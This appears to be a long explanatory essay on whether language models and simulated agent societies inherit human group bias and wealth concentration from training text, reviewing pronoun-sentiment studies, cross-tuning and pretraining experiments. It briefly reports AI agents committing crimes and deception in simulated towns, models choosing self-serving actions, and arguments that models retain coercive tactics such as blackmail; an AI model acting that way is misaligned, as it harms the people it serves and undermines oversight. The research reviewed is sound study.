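# Do AI systems trained on human text reproduce human tribalism and wealth concentration?

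## The question and what a model trained on text might copy

Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text, nearly all of which people wrote. Those people favoured their own families, parties and nations, and they lived in societies where a few members held much of the wealth. They also condemned favouritism and argued about fair shares, often in the same books. Developers now use language models to run agents, which are programs that act repeatedly in an environment instead of answering a single question, so it matters in practice which human habits these agents copy.

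Suppose a thousand copies of one model ran a town, where they traded, voted and chose their friends. Would they split into factions, and would a few of them end up with most of the money? If so, would training on human text be the reason, or would almost anything that trades and votes under the same rules do this?

Simulations of that size already exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, a model city in which more than 10,000 agents move about, work and consume, and OASIS, a simulated social network for up to a million agents. OASIS has produced group polarisation and herd effects, but its agents start from assigned roles, so some of this humanlike behaviour may come from those roles.

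*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that comes closer to the question. It ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days each. Every town had the same roles, starting resources and written bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Only the language model behind the agents differed. The ten agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived, committed no crimes and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. The Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived but committed 683 crimes, according to *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). The Grok 4.1 Fast town recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes, cast no votes and lasted about a week. In the fifth town, which mixed the four models, three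 agents survived.

The outcomes differed even though all four models ran under identical rules and had been trained on human text. The models varied in everything else their developers chose, including the exact corpus, the model's size and the later training. An experiment that swaps whole models cannot show which of these mattered.

### From text to agent

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a very large corpus and adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a corpus of T tokens, they reduce the average loss

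L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss at that token is 0.69; if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Over enough text, the average equals a constant, the unpredictability of the text itself, plus a term called relative entropy, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from those of the text. Training can only shrink the second part. It reaches zero, as Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, points out, only when the two distributions are identical.

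Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a sermon, a ransom note or a recipe. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, human preferences or rewards. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools and a memory and let it choose one action after another. Each agent in Emergence World had more than 120 tools, a log of events, a diary and a list of its relationships with the other agents.

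### What would count as factions and fortunes

"Tribalism" is a loose word, but its measurable core is group favouritism, which means treating members of one's own group better than others because of their membership. An agent that trades mostly with its neighbours because they live nearby is not showing group favouritism. Outgroup hostility means speaking negatively about members of another group, or harming them, because of their membership. An agent can show either favouritism or hostility without the other.

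Wealth concentration is a growing or persistently large share of total wealth in the hands of a few. The usual yardstick is the Gini coefficient, which compares every member with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is what member i holds, n is the number of members and x̄ is the average holding. If four people hold 1, 2, 3 and 14 coins, the average is 5. The six pairs differ by 1, 2, 13, 1, 12 and 11 coins, for a total of 40. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 80. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 5 = 160, so G is 0.5. G would be 0 if each person held 5 coins and 0.75 if one person held all 20. The maximum for n people is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

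That ceiling matters in small towns. Akkil and colleagues treat a Gini above 0.60 as substantial concentration and compute it over surviving agents only. With three survivors, as in their mixed town, the figure cannot exceed 0.67, and one agent's luck can change it a lot. In a town of a thousand where ten agents hold half of everything and the rest share the other half equally, the Gini is 0.49, which is below their threshold. The coefficient is also the same whether the same ten agents stay rich for a year or a different ten are rich every week, and whether or not the ten belong to one faction.

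### Four possible sources

If the town does split and its money does pile up, there are four explanations to consider, and more than one can be true.

- The pattern may be inherited content. The model shows it because its training text contained it, and other text would have produced another town.
- It may be an effect of the objective: it raises the score that the system is trained to raise, whatever the text contained. Hoarding could do this for an agent whose developers reward it for its final balance.
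- It may be an effect of the interaction rules, which would produce it in almost any population, including one that chose its trades at random.
- Or the agents may conform to observed behaviour. One steals, the others have the theft in their memories, and they steal too.

The mixed town in Emergence World is relevant to the last of these. Agents there behaved differently from agents on the same model in a town where every agent ran that model. Conformity would explain the difference, but so would the fact that having neighbours who steal changes which actions benefit an agent.

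The effects of content and objective are hard to separate in pretraining, because the next-token loss rewards a model for predicting whatever the text contains. A model trained on stories of feuding clans lowers its loss by predicting feuds, and one trained on stories of shared harvests does so by predicting sharing. The text supplies the favouritism and the objective makes the model learn it, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is responsible. They can be separated once the score depends on something other than the text, as it does when developers reward an agent for results. Resnik adds that models compress what they read, and in doing so connect words that never occur together but appear in similar contexts. Deleting every openly partisan sentence from a corpus might therefore leave the partisanship recoverable from the rest.

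The direct way to test whether a model has inherited something from its training text is to change the text and hold everything else fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for text about AI systems. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, addressed each as an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between a proper action and a self-serving one in short scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the self-serving action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the corpus, reduced it to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. That increase did not extend to scenarios the documents had not covered.

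Part of the effect remained after post-training. When both models had identical post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. So a small amount of text can change a model's choices considerably, sometimes in an unexpected direction. However, the test used two-option questions about AI conduct, and none of the added text was about groups or money.

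### The case that text transmits conduct

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) makes the broadest argument that a text predictor will copy what people do. The training text includes contracts, treaties, lawsuits, speeches and everyday talk, which record how people deal with one another under constraint. Sornette and colleagues sort these dealings using the anthropologist Alan Fiske's four relational models: sharing within a group whose members count as equivalent, ranking by authority, even exchange, and pricing. The text contains all four, along with their ugly extremes. They describe blackmail as a mix of authority and pricing, since one party dictates the terms and there is a price, and they place it on the same scale as ultimatums, debt traps and unequal treaties.

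Two of Fiske's models are directly relevant to the town. Communal sharing requires a boundary between members and outsiders, and market pricing between parties of unequal power is one way that fortunes grow.

Sornette and colleagues claim that a model trained on human text retains coercive patterns, which appear in its behavior under scarcity, threat or unequal power. They accept that models cooperate by default because most of the text is cooperative, and that training on human feedback strengthens this tendency. They also accept that a model can represent a strategy without always acting on it.

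They weaken this argument by also describing coercion as an equilibrium strategy in unequal exchanges and noting that goal-seeking agents in general tend to acquire resources and neutralise competitors. If that is right, an agent trained without human text should also learn to coerce, so human text isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

Resnik makes a narrower and tighter argument, using three statements about nurses in present-day America: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the word's meaning. The second happens to be true and is harmless. The third is also true, but using it to guess which guests at a party were nurses would cause offence. In a corpus all three are regularities, and pretraining cannot distinguish them. Post-training can change a model's overt statements without removing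 underlying prejudice. Resnik cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models that produced favourable statements about African Americans still showed prejudice against their dialect.

Resnik calls his article a position paper and means it to be provocative. He makes a good case that models learn biased associations and that pretraining cannot filter them out. But he does not show that these associations would lead an agent to give the town's money to its own side.

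### The case that text transmits ideals

Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* (2026) starts from the same corpus and draws a more hopeful conclusion. People bargain and fight in writing, but they also promise, accuse, justify and make excuses. A report of a great fortune, for example, often comes with one person's objection to it and another's defence. A promise binds the person who makes it, and people who make excuses accept the standard they want to be excused from. To predict how such exchanges continue, a model has to learn what counts as a breach and what counts as a decent answer. The essay calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what is reasonable and of how help and harm relate. Post-training then selects within it.

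The essay concedes that models "inherit all of us", including the worst, and interprets recent misconduct by AI systems as the kind of corner-cutting people do under pressure. Its view is closer to that of Sornette and colleagues than the titles suggest. Both expect AI systems to cooperate by default and to misbehave in recognisably human ways under pressure. They disagree about how much the norms in the training text limit that misbehaviour.

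The essay also names two findings that would count against its argument. One is that base models behave in equally human-like ways however a prompt is framed. The other is that post-training aligns a system built without human data as readily as it aligns a language model. These are fair tests of whether human text matters at all, but neither would show whether a model had copied people's ideals or their conduct.

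Human text also contains ideals that are not impartial. Writers have praised loyalty, honour, inheritance and the defence of one's people for as long as they have praised fairness, and Sornette and colleagues list caste systems and honour killings among the practices that societies have justified morally. A model that faithfully adopted human ideals could still favour its own group on principle.

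### What lies between text and behaviour

Both arguments assume that what is in the text ends up in what the agent does, and there are three reasons for doubt.

Text records human conduct selectively. A newspaper reports a theft but not the customers who paid. The idea of copying from text fits wealth concentration especially poorly, because accumulating wealth is hardly a habit of language. A model can learn the fact that a few people own a great deal without acquiring any tendency to accumulate wealth itself.

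Text also mixes many authors. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a good predictor has to simulate all of them and the characters they write about. They gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference for a job that David secretly wants, and the model continued with David writing a lukewarm one. It could equally continue a story about a loyal friend. On this view, post-training refines one of these many characters, the Assistant. It is unclear which group the Assistant would favour, because the corpus contains partisans of every side and their average is not a partisan. Researchers can look for what the partisans have in common by comparing how a model continues sentences about "we" and about "they". However, a thousand copies of one Assistant have no group loyalties to express until their environment divides them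 into groups. In a shorter companion post, *persona selection model*, Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

The third gap, between knowing a pattern and acting on it, has the most evidence. Cosmos Institute objects that playing saints and villains with equal skill does not make an actor a saint. It does not make the actor a villain either, which is a problem for the conduct view. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well the probabilities of 120 base models and their post-trained counterparts tracked 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, before there was any history to react to,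 but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also won 57 to 14 on one-shot games.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model from behaviour people exhibit towards behaviour people endorse. A standard result about one common form of post-training suggests how. The best policy under it is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀ is the base model's probability for a response x, r is the reward for it and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Say a base model shares its money with probability 0.3 and keeps it with probability 0.7. If sharing earns 2 more units of reward and β is 1, the probability of sharing rises to 0.76. Keeping has become rarer, but it is still there.

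The Cosmos Institute essay cites this experiment as support. But the experiment fits the conduct view at least as well, since the base models evidently represent the bluffing and retaliation that post-training de-emphasizes. The experiment also tested only prediction, and no model played a game on its own behalf.

*Coopshift* (2026) compares how models play games after supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers, and after a later alignment stage. In a public-goods game, a common-pool resource game and a volunteer game, the aligned versions cooperated more in a single decision but less in repeated play. In the other games, the direction of the change varied between model families. Life in a town involves repeated interactions, so a model's generous answer to a one-off question about fairness is weak evidence of how it will treat its neighbours weeks later.

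### What people would want on reflection

What people do and what they praise in print can both differ from what they would want if they thought it through. The standard statement of this third possibility is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which discusses what goal to give a very powerful AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they want to be and had matured further together.

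Another of Yudkowsky's cases is closer to tribalism. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He distinguishes the "human", meaning what people are, from the "humane", meaning what they wish they were.

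These idealised values, unlike the ideals in a corpus, are unwritten, so a model would have to infer them from what people did write. There may also be no single set of values to infer. Sornette and colleagues hold that humanity has no coherent set of values, and they cite Arrow's theorem, which shows that no procedure can combine everyone's rankings into one collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. Yudkowsky foresaw some of this, and wanted the system to stop and fail visibly instead of guessing where people's extrapolated wishes contradict each other or cannot be predicted.

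### What each view predicts

The explanations make different predictions about the town, but they can be true at the same time. For example, the town's factions might come from the training text, while the rules of trade might make some members rich.

| Main source | Factions | A few rich members | What should change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human conduct in the text | Agents favour their own side, most of all when resources run short | Agents with leverage use it and accumulate | Text that shows people behaving differently |
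| Professed ideals in the text | Agents mostly deal fairly across groups, except where the text praises loyalty | Agents share or redistribute, except where the text defends large fortunes | Text with different norms and criticism |
| Idealised values | Agents drop any favouritism that people would disown on reflection, even if the text praises it | Only the inequality that people would accept on reflection survives | Better information and reasoning |
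| The training objective | Factions form where taking sides raises the score | Agents hoard where hoarding raises the score | A different score |
| The interaction rules | Almost any population under the same rules splits | Wealth concentrates even among agents that choose at random | Different rules |
| Conformity to observed behaviour | Agents take sides if the first ones they see do | Agents hoard or share as the first ones do | Different early examples |

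## How group bias gets from training text into a model

To show that a model inherited a bias from its training text, a researcher has to find the bias in both, then change the text and see whether the model changes too. Three experiments each do part of this. One compares how people and models finish sentences about "us" and "them". Another swaps the later training of two models to find out which stage of training their biases come from. The third rewrites part of a pretraining corpus, but on a subject other than groups.

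### "We are" and "They are"

Social psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when it is based on something as trivial as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar bias in text written by language models. They had each model complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" until they had 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. They threw out fragments and near-repeats, which usually made up 40 to 70% of the raw output. A separate program then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

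For each model they fitted a logistic regression to the 2,000 labels:

log(odds that a sentence is positive) = α + β₁·W + β₂·V + β₃·L

W is 1 for a "we" sentence and 0 for a "they" sentence, V measures how varied the vocabulary is, and L is the sentence's length. The odds of a label are the probability that a sentence gets it divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio, e^β₁, is how many times higher the odds of a positive label are for a "we" sentence than for a "they" sentence with the same length and vocabulary variety. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Hu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 "ingroup solidarity". A second regression measures how many times higher the odds of a negative label are for "they" than for "we", and they call a ratio above 1 in that regression "outgroup hostility".

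In pooled results from the 56 models that could complete the bare prompt, the odds of being positive were 1.93 times as high for "we" sentences as for "they" sentences, and the odds of being negative were 2.15 times as high for "they" sentences. The relative differences in probability are smaller. For example, if 30% of "they" sentences were positive, about 45% of "we" sentences would be. If 20% of "we" sentences were negative, about 35% of "they" sentences would be.

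The 2023 preprint *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues) covered 56 models, and the published paper covers 77.

Human text has the same bias. Hu and colleagues took "We are" and "They are" sentences from four web corpora that developers use for pretraining, and scored them in the same way. The human "we" sentences were 68% more likely to be positive, and the "they" sentences were 70% more likely to be negative (69% in the preprint). At the starting rates in the example above, 42% of human "we" sentences would be positive, compared with 45% for the models, and 30% of human "they" sentences would be negative, compared with 35% for the models.

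So the bias is present in both the text and the models, at roughly similar strength. Hu and colleagues found that 44 of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average in solidarity, and 42 did not differ in hostility. The test is loose, though. According to the preprint's tables, the test counted both a small BLOOMZ model with a hostility ratio of 1.13 and a GPT-2 model with a ratio of 2.45 as indistinguishable from human text. Hu and colleagues also did not compare each model with its own corpus, so the match shows a resemblance between models and web text in general.

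The gap could also come from the program that scores the sentences, which learned sentiment from human tweets and might rate "we" sentences too positively. Hu and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten other methods, some of which only look up words in a list, and got broadly the same results.

### What the pronouns pick out

In web text, "they" can mean shoes, children or the writer's heroes as well as an outgroup, and "we" is often a company talking to its customers. One model in the experiment wrote "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience", which doesn't express loyalty to a group. If models mostly write about teams and services after "We are" and about politics and crime after "They are", the gap could come from the subject matter rather than group bias.

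Hu and colleagues tested this objection in the preprint's supplement. They sorted the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics, found that the two pronouns did lead to different topics, and added topic to the regression. With topic held fixed, 44 of the 51 models still showed solidarity, with an average odds ratio of about 2, but only 37 still showed hostility, with an average of about 2.3.

They also had GPT-2 continue prompts that name a group. One pair was "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and the other pairs named men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The odds ratios were similar to those for the bare pronouns. Both prompts in a pair name the same group and differ only in whether the speaker belongs to it, so hostility toward any of these groups cannot explain the gap. The model has picked up people's habit of speaking better of a group when they speak as members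 of it.

A model that has learned this kind of bias will tend to produce favorable text about whichever faction its prompt assigns it to, even if its output favored no faction beforehand.

Another limitation is that these experiments measure what models write about groups, not how they treat them, so a warm sentence about "us" is at best a hint of group favouritism. An agent could write coldly about another group and still trade with it fairly. To find out, researchers have to make agents divide points or money. The title of a commentary on the paper, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, goes further than the data, since the models only finished sentences.

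### Assistants and newer models

Most people never use a base model. Hu and colleagues also tested models after instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) and preference tuning (training on human judgements of the answers). These models' odds ratios were mostly below 2, and several models showed no significant bias.

Part of this drop may come from the prompt. An assistant that receives only the words "We are" tends to ask for the rest of the message. Hu and colleagues therefore supplied a random web sentence and asked for a new sentence to follow it, beginning with "We are" or "They are". Among the few models that could handle both kinds of prompt, the change lowered both biases in Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct and raised both in Google's text-bison. A fairer comparison uses pairs such as BLOOM and its instruction-tuned version BLOOMZ, which can both take the bare prompt.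 Across three such families, the tuned models' sentences were less hostile to "them" but no less warm about "us".

The biases also appear in real conversations with chatbots. Hu and colleagues collected 25,395 sentences beginning with the two phrases from public logs of such conversations. The chatbots' "we" sentences were 80% more likely to be positive than their "they" sentences, which were 57% more likely to be negative. The figures for users were 86% and 158%, so the users' sentences were considerably more negative about "them" than the chatbots' were.

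These findings come from older models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the newest models in the experiment are from early 2024. Later work has repeated the experiment on other models, using mixed methods.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, ran a Mandarin version on ten Chinese models and collected 297,600 responses. Nearly all the models were biased in the same direction as the English ones. The base models' responses showed much more hostility to "them" than warmth about "us". In the tuned models, many odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 would raise a 30% share of positive sentences to 34%.

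Liu and colleagues also used prompts of the form "As X, we are" and "As X, they are", where X was one of 240 social groups. In the base model they examined most closely, the ratios were typically above 1.4 for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but near or below 1 for Chinese ethnic groups. The gap therefore depends partly on the group, since a general association between "we" and praise would produce about the same gap for every group. These differences come from either the training text or what developers later did about it.

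Sentiment is a coarse measure of bias, because a sentence can be negative and harmless, like criticism of a policy, or positive and harmful, like a patronising compliment to women. In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore also scored toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. On a scale from 0 to 1, "they" sentences scored about 0.01 to 0.04 higher than "we" sentences in nearly all the models. Instruction tuning reduced this small gap less reliably than it reduced the gap in sentiment. In Chinese-language chat logs, they found the reverse of the English pattern. The users showed almost no bias, while the assistants' odds ratios were about twice as high. The logs contain few examples of some pronouns and come from GPT models, and Liu and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that assistants are not just echoing the person they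 are talking to.

*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models, namely OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok-3.0, Meta's Llama-3.1, Google's Gemma-2.0 and DeepSeek-3.1. All five showed solidarity with "us", and all but DeepSeek-3.1 showed hostility to "them". Both biases rose overall when the prompt assigned a political persona. The conservative personas were more hostile to "them" and the liberal ones warmer about "us", which again suggests that the bias depends on the point of view the model is writing from.

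Their numbers are hard to compare with the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 graded every sentence from 0 to 100, including its own, and its grades differed from those of human graders by 12.6 points on average. Prama and colleagues then averaged the grades for "we" and "they" sentences separately, so a high solidarity score does not show how much better the "we" sentences scored than the "they" sentences. None of these replications covers the leading models of late 2026.

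A year later, the same group looked for the bias inside two GPT-2 and two Llama models (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026, *Localized, unstable, and entangled*). They first had each model write 30 tokens after each prompt in 75 matched pairs, and the "we" continuations again used happier words. They then replaced the signals in selected connections between parts of the model with the signals produced by an altered prompt, and measured how far the bias score fell.

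Replacing the signal in the 1% of connections that mattered most cut the score by 36% in Llama-3, compared with 10% for an equal number chosen at random. It also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. So there seems to be no separate part responsible for tribalism that a developer could remove. This is roughly what one would expect if models learn the bias while learning how people use "we" and "they".

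Warmth about "us" and hostility to "them" also rely on partly different connections within a model. The two shared 76% of their 300 most important connections in the smallest GPT-2 and 33% in Llama-3. This supports measuring them separately, although Prama and colleagues warn against inferring a trend with model size from four models that differ in many ways. They also do not claim that a model identifies with any group.

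### Training on partisan tweets

The evidence so far comes from comparing finished models. Hu and colleagues instead changed the training text by further training 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. They kept the ordinary next-token objective and went through the tweets once.

| Text | Odds ratio for positive "we" sentences | Odds ratio for negative "they" sentences |
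|---|---|---|
| Human web corpora | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| The 12 models before the tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after the tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |

Before training on the tweets, the smallest GPT-2 completed "They are" with a remark about agents of change. The version trained on Republican tweets produced text about "the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the version trained on Democratic tweets described people "just as despicable as Trump supporters". Hostility increased more than solidarity. The same model can thus produce hostility toward either party, depending on which tweets it is trained on. This is one of the clearest cases in this literature of content inherited from training text.

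Hu and colleagues then edited the tweets. They found the sentences containing words like "we" or "they", scored their sentiment, and removed half or all of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both. This gave six edited versions of the data plus the full set, and they trained a fresh copy of the smallest GPT-2 on each of the seven.

Removing half left the biases close to those from the full data. Removing all of one kind lowered them further. Removing all of both kinds brought the biases down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and the model's solidarity almost vanished.

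Removing half of the positive "we" sentences from the tweets halves the odds that a "we" sentence is positive, whatever the starting numbers. If 60 of every 100 "we" sentences are positive, for example, the odds fall from 60 to 40 (1.5) to 30 to 40 (0.75). The odds ratio therefore halves too. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its new text would have lost about half of its odds ratio, but this one lost much less.

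Some biased sentences probably got past the filter, which used a different sentiment tool from the one that scored the output. But models also learn partisanship from text that a filter for "we" and "they" doesn't cover, such as a tweet that attacks a senator by name. The preprint has one small piece of evidence for this: GPT-2 trained on Republican tweets without any of the negative "they" sentences still produced slightly more negative "they" sentences than the original model. We would expect this from Resnik's argument about compression, since a model can learn an attitude from text that never states it outright.

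Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models instead of pretraining them because training a set from scratch would have cost too much. The objective was the same as in pretraining, but the tweets came last, and all of them came from partisan sources. In a web corpus, such tweets would be scattered among recipes and manuals. The experiment shows that the choice of training text can determine whether a model picks up group bias, but not how much of the bias in ordinary models comes from any given part of the web.

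### Which stage the bias comes from

A bias in a finished assistant could come from pretraining, instruction data or chance. Itay Itzhak and others had earlier found stronger cognitive biases in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which suggested that the instruction data was responsible. (Cognitive biases are systematic departures from rational choice, such as treating "90% survive" as better news than "10% die".) *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced a method called cross-tuning to check where such biases come from.

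The researchers started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is usually trained further on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of over a thousand kinds of language task. They trained each model separately on each of these instruction datasets, and repeated each pairing with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models. A random seed is a number that fixes chance details of training, such as the order of the examples.

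Each model then took tests for 32 biases, mostly in the role of a manager. Each test has a neutral version and a version designed to bring out the bias. In the neutral version of the anchoring test, the model decides what share of some equipment to allocate. In the other version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the normalised difference between the answers to the two versions. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive when the bias is in the same direction as in humans.

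A model's 32 scores make up a list, and the distance between two lists shows how differently two models behave. If the biases come from pretraining, the OLMo models should lie close together and so should the T5 models. If they come from the instruction data, the Tulu-2 models should lie together and so should the Flan models. Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings with the silhouette score, which for a single model is

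s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the other group. The average over all the models approaches 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and is about 0 if the grouping is meaningless.

Grouping by pretrained model gave a score of 0.104, while grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 for random groups. A standard algorithm allowed to form any two groups also reached 0.104, so it found no better division. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

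Pretraining clearly matters more than the choice between these two sets of instructions. But 0.104 is a low score, and it doesn't fully support the claim that pretraining "mainly" shapes the biases. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretraining and 1.33 between models with different pretraining, so on average two OLMo models differed from each other nearly as much as from a T5 model. When Itzhak and colleagues used scores from individual scenarios instead of averages, grouping the models by instruction data also did better than chance.

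The method can identify the stage of training a bias comes from, but not the text responsible. OLMo and T5 were pretrained on different corpora, but they also differ in size, architecture and how they split text into tokens, and T5 was trained on a different task, filling in missing stretches of text. Any of these differences could give the two models different biases, and Itzhak and colleagues list several as open candidates. Pretraining one model on different corpora would isolate the effect of the text, but they judged it too expensive.

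One of the 32 biases is in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. The clustering does not treat it separately, but the appendix gives its score for every run.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | In-group bias in the three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.14 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 | 0.31 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 | 0.49 |
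| T5 | Flan | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 | 0.19 |

Ten of the 12 runs favor the in-group, as people tend to. But the general conclusion about pretraining does not carry over to this bias. T5 is more biased than OLMo by 0.35 with Tulu-2 but less biased by 0.12 with Flan. Chance also affects the scores as much as the choice of model or dataset does. Of the three T5 runs on Flan, one scored 0.67 and the other two scored slightly below zero. With only three runs per combination, this table is not enough to determine where in-group bias comes from.

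The four averages were close to zero on two related tests. They were between −0.06 and 0.01 on "not invented here", the habit of dismissing ideas from outside one's own group, and between −0.06 and 0.02 on stereotyping. So these models often favoured insiders but didn't show much prejudice against outsiders.

The appendix also covers the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue things simply because they own them, which is as close as the experiment gets to wealth. All four averages for it were negative, from −0.06 to −0.55, so on the whole the models leaned the other way, though the runs again varied a lot. Human text is full of people clinging to their possessions, but these models did not reliably pick up the habit, which is a reason not to assume that an agent will hoard because people do.

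This experiment and the one with tweets seem to conflict. Swapping the instruction data changed the overall pattern of biases only a little, while a single pass through partisan tweets more than doubled the odds ratios. The difference is probably in what the later text was about. Tulu-2 and Flan are general collections, not designed to change how a model treats groups. Prama and colleagues (2025), by contrast, trained models to prefer balanced judgements over partisan ones and reduced the difference in sentiment between "we" and "they" by up to 69%. So biases from pretraining mostly survive ordinary instruction tuning, but training aimed at them can reduce them even late in the process.

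### Rewriting the pretraining corpus

Tice and colleagues ran the experiment that Itzhak and colleagues judged too expensive, but on a different subject. They added text about well-behaved AI to a pretraining corpus, which cut self-serving choices from 45% to 9%. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which explains why such experiments are rare.

Because the models shared an architecture and a training method, the edited text is the natural explanation for the differences between them. Cross-tuning lacks this control. However, Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per corpus, and the in-group scores above show how far a bias can move between seeds. Those runs varied the later tuning, though, and Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining is fairly stable. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance, but the six-point rise after adding stories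 of badly behaved AI is less certain.

The researchers also checked whether the models had merely memorised the right answers. They wrote the added documents to match one set of test questions and held back a second set, drawn from textbooks. On the second set, the ordinary model chose the self-serving action 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained with the good examples, so the effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

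Post-training reduced the effect but did not remove it. This post-training was simple by the standards of the leading laboratories, and Tice and colleagues leave open whether the difference would persist after more extensive post-training.

Tice and colleagues found that adding stories of AI systems behaving well helped much more than filtering out most discussion of AI, which required removing about 9% of the documents. They suggest this is because the added stories often show an AI system considering the bad option and rejecting it, while a model that has read nothing on the subject has no example to follow. The same may be true of group bias, but Hu and colleagues only removed sentences, and none of these experiments added stories of people who treat outsiders fairly.

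The timing of the text matters too. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in a short extra stage after the main training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read such examples throughout. Before post-training, late text had a larger effect than early text, for both good and bad examples.

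Text that comes last in training has an outsized influence, and the partisan tweets came last, so the odds ratios of 4.61 and 6.50 probably exaggerate the effect the same tweets would have inside a pretraining corpus. In both experiments, the effect of a text was not proportional to its quantity. Removing half of the biased tweets made little difference, and a tenth of the good stories had nearly as much effect as all of them.

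Tice and colleagues did not test tribalism or wealth, and their findings are harder to extend to those subjects than they seem. Their documents describe how AI systems behave, and in testing they tell the model that it is an AI system, so it only has to act like the AI systems it has read about. Partisan text describes human groups such as Republicans, Democrats, clans and nations, and an AI assistant belongs to none of them. That text can shape an agent's behavior only if the agent takes human groups as a guide to its own conduct or has a group of its own to speak for.

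## Why language-model agents favour their own group

A developer can assign an agent to a group with one line in a prompt, and the group doesn't have to be an existing one such as Republicans or a clan. Researchers have tested language models with versions of the experiment that first showed people favouring their own group even when the grouping was meaningless.

### Groups that mean nothing

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel told teenage schoolboys in Bristol that he was dividing them into two groups by how they had guessed the number of dots on a screen, but he divided them at random. Each boy then split money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Most boys gave more to their own group. In a later version, based on supposed tastes in painting, many accepted less money for their own group to widen its lead over the other. Minimal-group experiments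 like these test whether a label alone can produce favouritism, without the usual reasons for loyalty such as friendship and past favours.

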